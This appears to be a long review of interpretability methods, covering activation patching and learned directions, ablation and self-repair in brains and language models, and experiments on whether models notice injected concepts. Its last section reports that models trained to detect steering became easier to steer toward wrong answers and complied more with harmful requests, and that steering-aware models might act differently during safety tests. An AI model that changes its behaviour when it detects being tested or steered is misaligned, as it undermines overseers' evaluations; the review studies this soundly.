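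The excess might instead arise because the two sentences in some tasks differ in more than the feature of interest. For example, "senators" and "minister" differ in meaning as well as number. If the irrelevant difference counteracted the change in the answer, the whole-state effect would be too small to be a fair standard. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore built pairs in which only the number changes, such as "senators" and "senator". At the last state, the learned direction's effect still exceeded the total effect in all 84 combinations of model and task.

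Training a direction to match the effect of copying the whole state at the same place also removed most of the excess inside the network. But a direction trained to reach the total effect still overshot at places where the whole state has little influence. Some of the largest excesses came from untrained directions. Outside the tasks about people's names, a direction halfway between the average change in the state and the average gradient had 2.11 times the summed whole-state effect.

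The size of a learned direction's effect therefore depends heavily on what the experimenter trained the direction to do. Matching the whole-state effect is a better target, but it doesn't guarantee a better direction. The mixture of units 1 and 2 matches that effect exactly, so the search could still settle on it.

### What this does to a published ranking

CausalGym, a benchmark from 2024, ranks seven methods of finding representations on 29 grammatical tasks. Methods score higher when their patches change the log odds more, and DAS scored highest. CausalGym also reports the score for copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculated from these scores that the median DAS score was 2.1 to 3.1 times the whole-state score at every published model size.

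They also found that the released code passes the positions of words in the base and source sentences in the wrong order, which matters on 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected the order, the scores for differences of averages and linear probes rose almost to the whole-state score on those tasks. DAS still scored above the whole-state score on all 19 tasks in each of the five models they reran.

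To find the source of DAS's lead, they mapped the effects again in six models and compared the methods at the places where DAS scored best. Its entire lead came from its margin over whole-state patching at those places. The ranking therefore doesn't show that DAS finds better places or cleaner representations. CausalGym's own control supports this. Subtracting the score each method gets with arbitrary labels removed DAS's median advantage over whole-state patching in all but the two smallest of nine models.

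The re-examination did not overturn every earlier result. CausalGym had traced how a model carries information from a word such as "no" to a later word such as "any", and the same path appeared when the researchers copied whole states. In another published result, a learned sentiment direction had scored 109.8% at a place where copying the whole state gives exactly 100%. A rerun gave 114.7%, with an interval of 85.0% to 137.4%, so the excess over 100% may be noise.

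### Alignments that can fit any algorithm

DAS normally searches for straight directions, but the underlying theory doesn't require representations to take that form. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let DAS transform the state in far more flexible ways before swapping part of it. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a transformation can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task.

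One assumption is that every input produces a different state at each layer. A flexible enough transformation can then identify which input produced a state and encode the value that the algorithm assigns to that input. After the swap, it can output a state that makes the network give the required answer. The transformation itself computes the algorithm's values, so the match provides no evidence about how the network computes.

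Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in practice, using sentences about two people, like those in the GPT-2 experiment, and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Flexible transformations reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer transformation fitted almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

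Two results make this less discouraging. Straight directions followed the model's real performance more closely than flexible transformations did, and came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. The flexible transformations also failed when the training and test sentences contained different names, which suggests they had memorised details of the names. Sutter and colleagues still see no principled way to decide how flexible a transformation should be.

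Testing DAS on new names is also worthwhile, but it doesn't stop the learned direction from having a larger effect than a copy of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the direction's effect still exceeded the total effect on new sentence templates with two names, in all 13 models with usable data. A learned direction can rely on a change that all the sentences share, so it doesn't have to be fitted to particular sentences.

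### The check, step by step

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned direction with a copy of the whole state at the same place. In practice, the experimenter would do the following:

1. Copy the whole state at that place, on its own and together with each other part of the sentence at the same layer. Use the training pairs to find the combination in which the place adds most to the effect, then measure that contribution on new pairs.
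2. Patch along the learned direction on the same new pairs and divide its effect by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is reliably above 1, the excess comes from the choice of direction and is not extra evidence about the place.
3. If the learned direction has an effect but the whole state doesn't, don't conclude that the model uses that place.
4. Repeat the learned patch with all later attention weights fixed at their unpatched values, to find out whether it works by changing where heads attend.

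For the film review, the results were as follows, as multiples of the total effect:

| Place | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | About 0 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| Last state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

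At "sweet" in layer 8, the learned direction has about as large an effect as a copy of the whole state, so the size of its effect is no reason to doubt it. The lower ratio in layer 2 doesn't count against the direction either, because the whole-state figure may include an effect that this position has only in combination with another word. No attention heads come after the last state, so fixing attention there makes no difference and the excess comes from geometry alone.

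### What copying the whole state can miss

Copying a whole state at one place can have no effect even if the model uses that place, because another place may supply the same information, as in an OR gate. Testing pairs of places helps, but it would miss information that the model spreads over three or more. Tanyel and Ayvaz also copied only the state at the last token of each part of a sentence, so they would miss anything that earlier tokens pass on separately.

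Copying the whole state also shows only the net effect of its features. If two features change the log odds by 3 and −3, copying both leaves the log odds unchanged, although the model may compute with each of them. Separating them on the same prompts requires patching part of the state, so we can't dismiss a partial patch's effect just because copying the whole state doesn't produce it. An experimenter could also copy the whole state on other prompts where only one of the two features changes.

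Copying a whole state can also have an unnaturally large effect. In Pythia-410M, copying the states at the adjective and the verb of a film review changed the answer by about 120% of the total effect at two layers, which means the mixture of old and new states moved the answer further than the source review itself did.

Comparing sizes also can't show that a direction is the right one. The direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in the residual stream has a ratio above 1, and the misleading mixture in their three-unit network has a ratio of exactly 1. The experimenter has to look inside the network to detect the mixture, which raises unit 2 to 2 although it is 0 on every ordinary input. Liu and Chen's neuron-range check would detect this.

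## Removing a component and allowing for compensation

Copying a state into a model tests what that state can do. To find out whether the model relies on a component, experimenters usually remove it and check whether the behaviour persists. But the removal also changes what the rest of the network does, which can hide or exaggerate the component's role. Neuroscientists have encountered both problems.

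### A song that returns after a lesion

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy et al., 2015) reports that temporarily silencing Nif, a small songbird brain region that sends signals to the song-control region HVC, severely disrupted the birds' courtship songs. Yet birds recover their songs spontaneously after Nif is permanently destroyed, which should do at least as much damage as silencing it. The same mismatch appeared in rats, where temporarily silencing the motor cortex severely disrupted a learned movement that rats regain after permanent lesions of the same area.

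The birds' results arose because suddenly losing input from Nif disrupted HVC's own function. After a permanent lesion, HVC and the song recovered together within days, which fits the idea that HVC's neurons gradually return to their usual level of activity.

Suppose an HVC neuron fires when its input reaches 5. Nif supplies a steady 3, and another region supplies a song signal that alternates between 1 and 2. The neuron then fires whenever the signal is 2. Without Nif, the input never exceeds 2 and the neuron stops firing, although Nif carried no information about the song. If the neuron's threshold drops from 5 to 2 over the following days, it again fires whenever the signal is 2.

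Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, warn that these manipulations are hard to interpret when a function is distributed over a large network. Silencing one circuit may cause a deficit by suddenly changing the input to downstream circuits that could otherwise have performed their function.

Nif's role in this example is permissive, like that of petrol in a car. Slonina and colleagues mention a proposal to treat recovery from a permanent lesion as the defining sign of a permissive area. They note, however, that an animal may also recover after losing an instructive area, because another circuit takes over its role or the animal learns to do the task with different cues. The evidence about HVC is therefore more informative than the recovery alone, because it shows what the silencing disturbed.

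### Activity that the other hemisphere restores

A network can also make up for a loss almost immediately. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) used light to silence the premotor cortex in one hemisphere while mice prepared a movement. This disrupted the activity there, but if the other hemisphere was still working, it compensated, and the activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement.

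Hu and colleagues describe three possibilities. Each hemisphere might depend only on its own uninterrupted activity, the two might hold redundant copies of the plan, or each might need the other to maintain its activity. After one-sided silencing, the silenced hemisphere recovered its activity, which counts against the first. Li and colleagues also cut the fibres that connect the hemispheres and found that each could maintain its activity alone, which counts against the third. That leaves the second possibility, with two copies of the plan, either of which can restore the other.

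### A decision area that seemed dispensable

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) in monkeys that judged the direction of motion and answered with an eye movement. While a monkey watches the display, the firing of LIP neurons gradually rises or falls, faster when the motion is stronger, as if the neurons were adding up the evidence. LIP firing also predicted the monkeys' choices better than MT firing did, averaging 0.70 compared with 0.54 on a measure where 0.5 means no relation between firing and choice on identical displays.

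The researchers then silenced each area with the drug muscimol. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which could easily be due to chance, and didn't shift their choices towards either side. The drug did work in LIP. Nearby electrodes showed that the neurons had gone quiet, and when the monkeys were free to choose between two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often.

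An earlier study had found that electrically stimulating LIP biases such decisions, which seemed to conflict with the silencing results. Katz and colleagues note that the current can also activate connected areas. They also looked for signs of compensation, but performance didn't change within or across sessions. In six further sessions, they placed both targets on the side that the silenced LIP serves, to limit help from the other hemisphere, and still saw no clear effect. They concluded that LIP doesn't appear critical for these decisions, but allowed that other areas might make it unnecessary.

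Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced about one and a half times as much of LIP in one hemisphere of four monkeys, and analysed the first hundred trials separately. Two monkeys judged motion, and two judged which of two flashes came first. After the silencing, all four chose the target on the affected side less often. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they answered correctly on about 60% of trials when the correct target was on the affected side, and on 80% to 100% when it was on the other side.

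The bias mostly disappeared within about 500 trials, and the three monkeys that received muscimol also began later sessions with a smaller bias. LIP's neurons stayed silent throughout, so LIP itself hadn't recovered. At the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys still preferred treats on the unaffected side, so they had compensated only on the trained task.

Averaging over a long session can hide such an effect. A bias of 20 percentage points that fades steadily over 500 trials averages only about 3 points over 1,500. But this doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Katz and colleagues had looked for changes within sessions. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that silencing a smaller part of LIP had weaker effects and allowed faster compensation, and that monkeys had less reason to add up evidence over time with the earlier display. Both suggestions are plausible, but testing them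 would require varying the silenced volume and the display in the same animals.

The new result also doesn't establish that LIP adds up evidence. Silencing it produced a bias against one side but had no consistent effect on sensitivity. The bias resembled the neglect that patients show after damage to one side of the brain. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that we should expect a bias, because the intact LIP still represents the evidence for both answers.

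### The Hydra effect

Language models can compensate for a removed component within a single run. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports removing layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts about facts. The researchers first measured each layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer if every other component stays the same. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt and measured how far the logit fell.

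For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. Without compensation, it should have been at least as large, because later layers also lose their usual input. In one example, removing the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the loss.

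McGrath and colleagues give two simple rules that would produce such results. A component normally outputs *u*, and a later one adds something to it:

- **Erasure:** the later component always subtracts whatever the earlier one outputs, so the total is always 0.
- **Self-repair:** the later component adds nothing while the earlier one outputs *u*, and adds *u* otherwise, so the total is always *u*.

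Removing the earlier component changes nothing in either case, even though the component never influenced the total under erasure and supplied the whole total in every ordinary run under self-repair. An experimenter therefore can't distinguish the two cases from the ablation result alone.

### Repair by normalisation and by cancelled opposition

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looked for the same effect after removing single attention heads, on ordinary training text and in several model families. It defines self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up as a drop in the final logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

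Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a head even improved the prediction. Part of the repair came unexpectedly from the normalisation before the output. Suppose the final state is (6, 8), normalisation divides it by its length, and the correct token's logit is ten times the first number of the result. The length is 10, so the logit is 6. One head contributed (2, 2). If the length stayed at 10, removing this head would lower the logit to 4. But the remaining state, (4, 6), has a length of only about 7.2, so the logit is about 5.5. Normalisation has reversed about three-quarters of the loss, although no other component has changed its output.

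Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, a rough figure they give both as a share of a head's direct effect and as a share of the repair. Zeroing a head can distort the length especially strongly. In a small Pythia model, zeroing one head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. To limit such side effects, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or keeping the normalisation factor at its original value.

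Rushing and Nanda call another mechanism anti-erasure. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the earlier component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama 7B, the single most important neuron compensated for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. However, the important neurons varied between prompts, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

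### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that ablation does have a dose. In their view, the later components that seem to repair the damage behave as they always do, and ablation changes only the signal they respond to.

The main task is to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. In versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the paper identifies one or two neurons per model that carry a little over half of the effect on the verdict, and calls them the core.

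Instead of deleting the core's signal, they vary it along a scale called λ:

core activation = midpoint + λ × (half the difference between this statement and its partner)

At λ = 1, the core has its ordinary value. At λ = 0, it is halfway between its values for the two statements and favours neither verdict. At λ = −1, it has the value for the opposite verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call λ the dose, although λ = 1 means no intervention. In units of the model's own change, which we also used to measure steering vectors, the size of the intervention is (1 − λ)/2.

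Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some λ. If a core neuron is 4 on a true statement and 0 on its partner, zeroing it on the true statement gives λ = −1, which inserts the signal for "false" instead of removing the signal. If the values are 6 and 4 on another pair, zeroing the neuron gives λ = −5, far outside the natural range. Zeroing the neuron throughout therefore applies a different λ to each pair, none of them chosen by the experimenter. Replacing the neuron's value with its average is closer to neutral over the whole dataset, but not for every pair.

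For each value of λ, the researchers measured how much a later unit supported the correct verdict. A unit here is either a neuron or a direction that they obtained from the model's weights. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the lead of the correct verdict fell. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the results followed a straight line quite closely:

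contribution = constant + slope × λ

The constant accounts for information that reaches the unit by routes other than the core. Ahmad and colleagues call units with a negative slope counterweights and units with a positive slope relays.

Suppose the core itself adds 6λ to the correct verdict's lead, and a later unit has a constant of 1 and a slope of −3. For comparison, we can replace this unit with a true backup, which switches on only when the core's signal is gone.

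| λ | Core | Counterweight (1 − 3λ) | Lead with counterweight | Backup | Lead with backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| ½ | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| −1 | −6 | 4 | −2 | 3 | −3 |

Going from λ = 1 to λ = 0 removes 6 points of support from the core, but the lead falls by only 3 in both cases, because each unit's contribution rises by 3. The counterweight follows the same rule throughout, which is to oppose whatever signal the core sends. Its opposition disappears with the signal at λ = 0, and at λ = −1 it helps the right verdict because the core favours the wrong one. An experimenter who tested only λ = 1 and λ = 0 would see the same rise in both cases and might say that the model had recruited the unit each time. Testing λ = ½ distinguishes the two units, because the counterweight's contribution has already changed by 1.5 and the backup's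 hasn't changed.

If the later unit is a counterweight, the loss of 3 fairly measures how much the verdict depends on the core's signal, because the unit offsets half of that signal in every ordinary run too. If it is a backup, the loss understates the core's role, because the core supplied the entire lead of 6 before the ablation.

### How well the law holds

Of 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. A reliable slope doesn't prove that the response is a straight line, but there is better evidence for that. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, which weren't used in the fit, with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. However, if a backup switched on at a different λ for each pair of statements, averaging over hundreds of pairs could hide the switches and produce what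 looks like a line.

The models' weights provide separate evidence of a standing connection. Units whose input weights better matched what the core writes to the residual stream tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The match doesn't predict the slope's sign, so it can't identify counterweights by itself.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small on the sentences about Mary and John, the task on which earlier researchers had first reported "backup" heads that took over when others were removed. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the supposed backup was the release of a coupling that was already active.

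A negative slope doesn't quite establish that ablation released opposition. A head with a constant of 3 and a slope of −3 contributes nothing in an ordinary run and 3 when the core's signal is gone. It would count as a counterweight, but many people would call it a backup that switches on gradually. The experimenter also has to find a negative contribution at λ = 1. The researchers found one for the unit they feature in each of the four larger models, but some of the other units they examined were inactive in an ordinary run.

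Rushing and Nanda had suggested a different explanation for the backup heads, in which a head that performs a task also removes the signal that the task still needs doing. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head can respond to it. They supported this by giving the backup heads the state that the earlier heads normally receive, after which the backup heads began to copy names. This explanation could be compatible with the dose law, because a head that responds in proportion to a leftover signal would also follow a line. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call that response repair.

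McGrath and colleagues wondered why a model would learn to repair damage that it never suffers in use, and speculated that components sometimes break during training. If later components oppose earlier ones in every run, as Patrawala and colleagues found for neighbouring layers, we don't need to assume that the model learned a special response to damage, though we would still have to explain what the opposition is for.

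The two studies also differ about normalisation, which accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked. The results may not really conflict, because removing a whole head often shortens the final state, while moving a neuron to its value for the opposite verdict needn't.

It is still unclear how widely the law holds. Apart from the test on GPT-2, the evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer. The researchers also chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays doesn't describe the models in general. Beyond λ = −1, the responses level off. λ also requires a matched partner for every prompt, and the ordinary text that Rushing and Nanda used has no such partners. Uncontrolled doses may explain why self-repair looked so noisy there, but checking this would require a comparable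 scale for ordinary text.

### Where the comparison with brains fails

A language model's weights stay the same during a run, so later layers respond to an ablation using abilities they already had, and their response doesn't change with repeated prompts. The monkeys, by contrast, needed hundreds of trials to lose their bias, and birds need days to recover their song. The recovery of a movement plan by a mouse's intact hemisphere is a much closer parallel to self-repair, because it happens too quickly to require relearning.

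*Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that the optogenetics pioneer Karl Deisseroth isn't surprised that temporary and permanent manipulations have different effects, because the brain operates on several timescales. An experimenter can't use this difference in a model with fixed weights. Suppose a component supplies a steady 3 that later layers need, as Nif did in the example. Zeroing it will disrupt those layers for as long as the ablation lasts, because nothing will lower their thresholds. The experimenter can avoid this by replacing the component's output with its average, which keeps the steady 3.

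The closest equivalent of a lasting lesion would be to remove the component and then continue training the model. If the behaviour returned, this would show that the model could learn to manage without the component, but it might still have relied on it beforehand. Even without further training, a model that writes a long answer during an ablation can react to its earlier mistakes in the text. This is another reason to measure the effect on the next token as well as on the finished answer.

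### What null and positive results license

If the behaviour survives an ablation, the model can produce it without the component's usual signal, on those prompts and with that replacement. The intact model may still use the component. Jeurissen and colleagues summarise the problem as "causation does not imply necessity".

A good next step is to measure the component's direct effect on the answer in the unmodified run. If that effect is large, the component deserves further tests even if removing it changes little. The experimenter can then remove it together with the later components whose contributions rose, which would also expose an OR gate. If removing the whole group impairs performance much more than removing those later components alone, the component was making a real contribution that the first test missed. Weakening the component by intermediate amounts can show whether the later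 components were already responding to the signal or became active only after it was lost.

Freezing the later components at their ordinary values measures only the removed component's direct effect. In the table's example, removing the core while the counterweight stays at −2 lowers the lead from 4 to −2, a direct effect of 6. This result comes from a combination that the model wouldn't produce, in which the counterweight opposes a signal that is no longer there.

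If the behaviour breaks, it depended on something the replacement changed, which may be the component's signal but may also be the length of the state or a steady input that later layers need. A second task can help rule out general damage. In three of their MT-silencing sessions, Katz and colleagues moved the motion to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons didn't cover, and the monkeys' performance recovered. The equivalent for a language model is a task of similar difficulty that shouldn't need the component.

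Comparing replacements helps narrow down why removing a component breaks a behaviour. Suppose zeroing the component breaks the behaviour, but replacing its output with its average, or with its value on a matched prompt, doesn't. The behaviour then probably depends on the component's steady output and not on how that output varies between prompts, unless another component compensates for the lost variation. If the value from the matched prompt changes the model's answer to the correct one for that prompt, that is much better evidence that the component carries information the model uses.

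## Asking a model whether it notices an injected concept

Most experiments so far have induced behaviour that models also show without stimulation, such as refusing requests or translating words, so experimenters can compare a stimulated run with an ordinary one. Some researchers now inject a concept into a model and ask whether it notices an injected thought. A "yes" can only be correct if somebody has intervened, so no ordinary run shows the same behaviour. Experimenters therefore have to find out what the components that produce the "yes" do in ordinary runs.

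### Noticing and naming

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, 2025) introduced this experiment, using Anthropic's Claude models. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations, then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added this vector to the model's activations, starting just before the question and continuing to the end of the reply.

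A bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model could name the concept without noticing the injection. Answering "yes" before mentioning bread requires something more. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Random vectors worked less well, and Opus 4.1 noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials even at four times the strength.

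Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts in two large open models and scored whether a model reported an injected thought separately from whether it named the right concept. At each model's best layer, Qwen3-235B reported detecting a thought in 53.9% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time. They conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

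The wrong guesses of "apple" are weaker evidence than they seem. By definition, wrong guesses come from trials where the content didn't reach the answer, and a model that could read the content on some trials but not others would also fall back on a default word. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers replaced the model's "Ok." before the question with the concept word, such as "Bread." At one layer this raised correct naming in Qwen from 6.1% to 23.8%, while detection rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. The model can evidently use the text to name a concept, so a correct name doesn't show that it read the concept from its own state.

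### A default "no" that the injection weakens

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the circuit behind the "yes" in Gemma 3 27B. With 500 concepts injected at layer 37 of 62, the model claimed to detect a thought on about 39% of trials, and it did so on none of the trials without an injection. The researchers split the MLPs' outputs into features, as in Anthropic's circuit tracing, and found two kinds that matter:

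- **Evidence carriers** are most common just after the injection layer and become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them. Some respond to particular topics, such as geology when the concept is granite, and others to interjections.
- **Gates** are in layers 45 to 61 and push the answer towards "No". They are most active when nobody injects anything, and many become less active as the injection grows, whether the experimenter adds the vector or subtracts it.

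The carriers suppress the gates, which support "No". Suppose "No" leads "Yes" by 3 logits on an ordinary run, and the gates add 5 logits to "No". An injection that halves the gates' activity removes 2.5 logits, so "No" still leads by 0.5. An injection that silences the gates removes all 5, so "Yes" leads by 2.

Two patching experiments support this account. Returning the gates to their uninjected values during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying gate values from injected runs into uninjected ones produced reports of an injection on up to 25.1% of trials. So the gates are partly necessary and partly sufficient for a "yes" answer. But both experiments depend on injections, so neither shows what the gates do on ordinary text.

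The base model, before any training as an assistant, lacks this ability. It claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often with one, and its main gate responded much more weakly. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released versions from each stage of training. It began to distinguish the two kinds of trial only after direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The prompt also matters, since false positives returned when the researchers asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, or had it write a story about an AI in the experiment.

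### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might also make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by asking questions whose answer is clearly no, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. For 40 combinations of layer and strength, they measured how much the injection raised the logit of "Yes" relative to "No". The rise was almost identical for the Moon question and the question about an injected thought, with a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.006 logits. A "yes" from this model is therefore not evidence that it noticed the injection.

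Lindsey had run a similar control on Claude and found no increase in "yes" answers. But counting answers can miss a general shift toward "yes". Suppose the logit for "No" is higher than the logit for "Yes" by 15 on the Moon question and by 5 on the question about thoughts, and the injection adds 5 to the "Yes" logit on both. The probability of "yes" then rises from 0.7% to 50% on the question about thoughts but stays below 0.01% on the Moon question.

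A result in *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) fits this worry. The researchers injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the start of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking the model about the injection. When the model was also given a document explaining how it might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. The probability barely changed for questions with obvious answers, but it shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points for questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, it shifted more for these questions than for the question about injection.

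In larger models, a general push toward "yes" can't be the whole explanation. Lederman and Mahowald found that injection often raised the odds of "yes" in the middle layers at least tenfold on the question about thoughts, even when the model went on to answer "no". It lowered those odds on plainly false questions. In other controls, though, Qwen was as likely at many layers to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, where it reported injections in itself clearly more often than in another model, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands.

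A task with several possible answers avoids the problem, because a uniform push towards "yes" can't favour the right one. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of five sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which one. At the best layer and strength, the model was right about 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy at the best setting overstates how well the model usually does, though. With ten sentences, its average over all settings was 16.8%, compared with 10% for guessing.

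*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a similar task to study how models locate an injection. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten labelled words, or nowhere, and read the model's answer directly from its logits. For concepts chosen because they worked well, three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters identified the right word on 44% to 66% of trials.

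In each model, one or two "router" heads mostly determined which word the model reported, and a group of 32 earlier heads affected whether it reported any. Restoring the earlier heads' uninjected outputs made the model answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried the location. This resembles the gating in Gemma 3 27B, although Macar and colleagues found that attention mattered little there. The difference may arise because attention heads must carry the effect of an injection at a single word to the answer.

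A model could locate an injection without a general ability to monitor its thoughts. The injection made the router heads attend more to the token just after the disturbed word. A head that attends to whatever stands out and copies the label beside it could produce the right answer.

### Training a model to notice

Developers can also train the ability directly. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on examples with and without injections. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from detecting 7.9% of injections to 95.5% on concepts absent from the training. It correctly named 71.2% of the injected concepts and had no false positives. The models learned a fairly narrow skill. Gemma 2 9B correctly ignored 94% of random vectors of the same length, and detected vectors built by other methods only when they pointed in a similar direction to the training vectors.

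The trained models were also easier to steer. When Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the success rate was 4 to 25 percentage points higher than before the training. They suggest that the components that produce the report don't counteract the vector's effect on other answers. Part of the increase may have occurred because the trained models stayed fluent at the highest strength, whereas 55% of the untrained Qwen model's answers were incoherent and so couldn't count as the intended wrong answer. The fine-tuning also weakened Qwen's refusals, raising compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% without any steering.

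These results matter for safety tests that steer a model against its representation of being tested. If the model can detect the steering, its behaviour may change partly because it noticed the steering and partly because its suspicion was removed. But the training may have created the ability to detect steering, so we can't infer from the 95.5% what an ordinary model does with its own states.

### What the circuit does without an injection

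A model could use a general check for unusual states to judge how predictable the text is. In Gemma 3 27B, many gates respond to pushes in either of two opposite directions, as a detector of unusual states would. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) also found that the same model reported an injection on 48.5% of trials where nothing was injected and the prompt merely told it to be obsessed with some concept, but on only 10.9% of trials with a real injection.

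The prompt in that comparison openly plants an idea, and the model could choose only between an injected thought and no injected thought. It may have inferred its answer from the text, and Singh and colleagues didn't record whether the gates responded. When Lederman and Mahowald inserted an out-of-place "Bread." into each model's response without injecting anything, neither model claimed to detect a thought. Random vectors also rarely trigger detection, so any check must be limited to certain kinds of unusual state.

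The ability to detect injected concepts may be a by-product of assistant training, which may teach a model to deny having thoughts. A strong injection may simply disrupt that denial. This would explain why the base model lacks the ability and why many gates respond to text in or just before negative answers. Deleting the direction associated with refusal also raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. If so, the link from carriers to gates could be a dormant pathway.

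But the gates still responded to injection after the researchers deleted the refusal direction, so they aren't just part of refusal. Preference training on any single subject area also gave the model some ability to distinguish injected trials, so it doesn't seem to need specific training in denying thoughts, although it could still have learned a more general habit of answering "no".

Lindsey's best evidence that a model can monitor its ordinary thoughts comes from a situation that can arise without an injection. The experimenter inserts "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asks whether the model meant to say it. Claude usually calls it an accident. Injecting the bread vector before the reply made Opus 4.1 more likely to accept the word as intended, while injecting it afterwards had no similar effect. The answer therefore depends partly on the model's earlier state.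 Judging whether a word was intended and detecting an injected thought probably use different mechanisms, because injection worked best slightly over halfway through the model for the first and about two-thirds of the way through for the second.

An experiment on natural states could separate these accounts. Lindsey found that when Claude models are told to think about aquariums while copying a sentence, their states on that sentence represent aquariums. If Gemma does the same, an experimenter could have it copy one sentence in three separate runs, with instructions to think about aquariums, volcanoes or penguins. They would replace the volcano run's states on the sentence with the whole states from the aquarium run, prevent later positions from attending to the instruction, and ask, "Were you thinking about aquariums?" They would then repeat the test with the penguin run's states. A check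 for unusual states should respond about equally to both patches, because both conflict with the volcano instruction. Only a monitor of the thought's content should respond more to the aquarium states.

Two simpler comparisons, without any patching, would test the other accounts:

| Comparison | General check | Learned "no" | Monitor of thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with an out-of-place word, compared with the same text without it | Gates less active | No difference | No difference |
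| Factual question with the answer "yes", compared with one with the answer "no" | No difference | Gates less active | No difference |
| Aquarium states, compared with penguin states | No difference | No difference | Gates less active |

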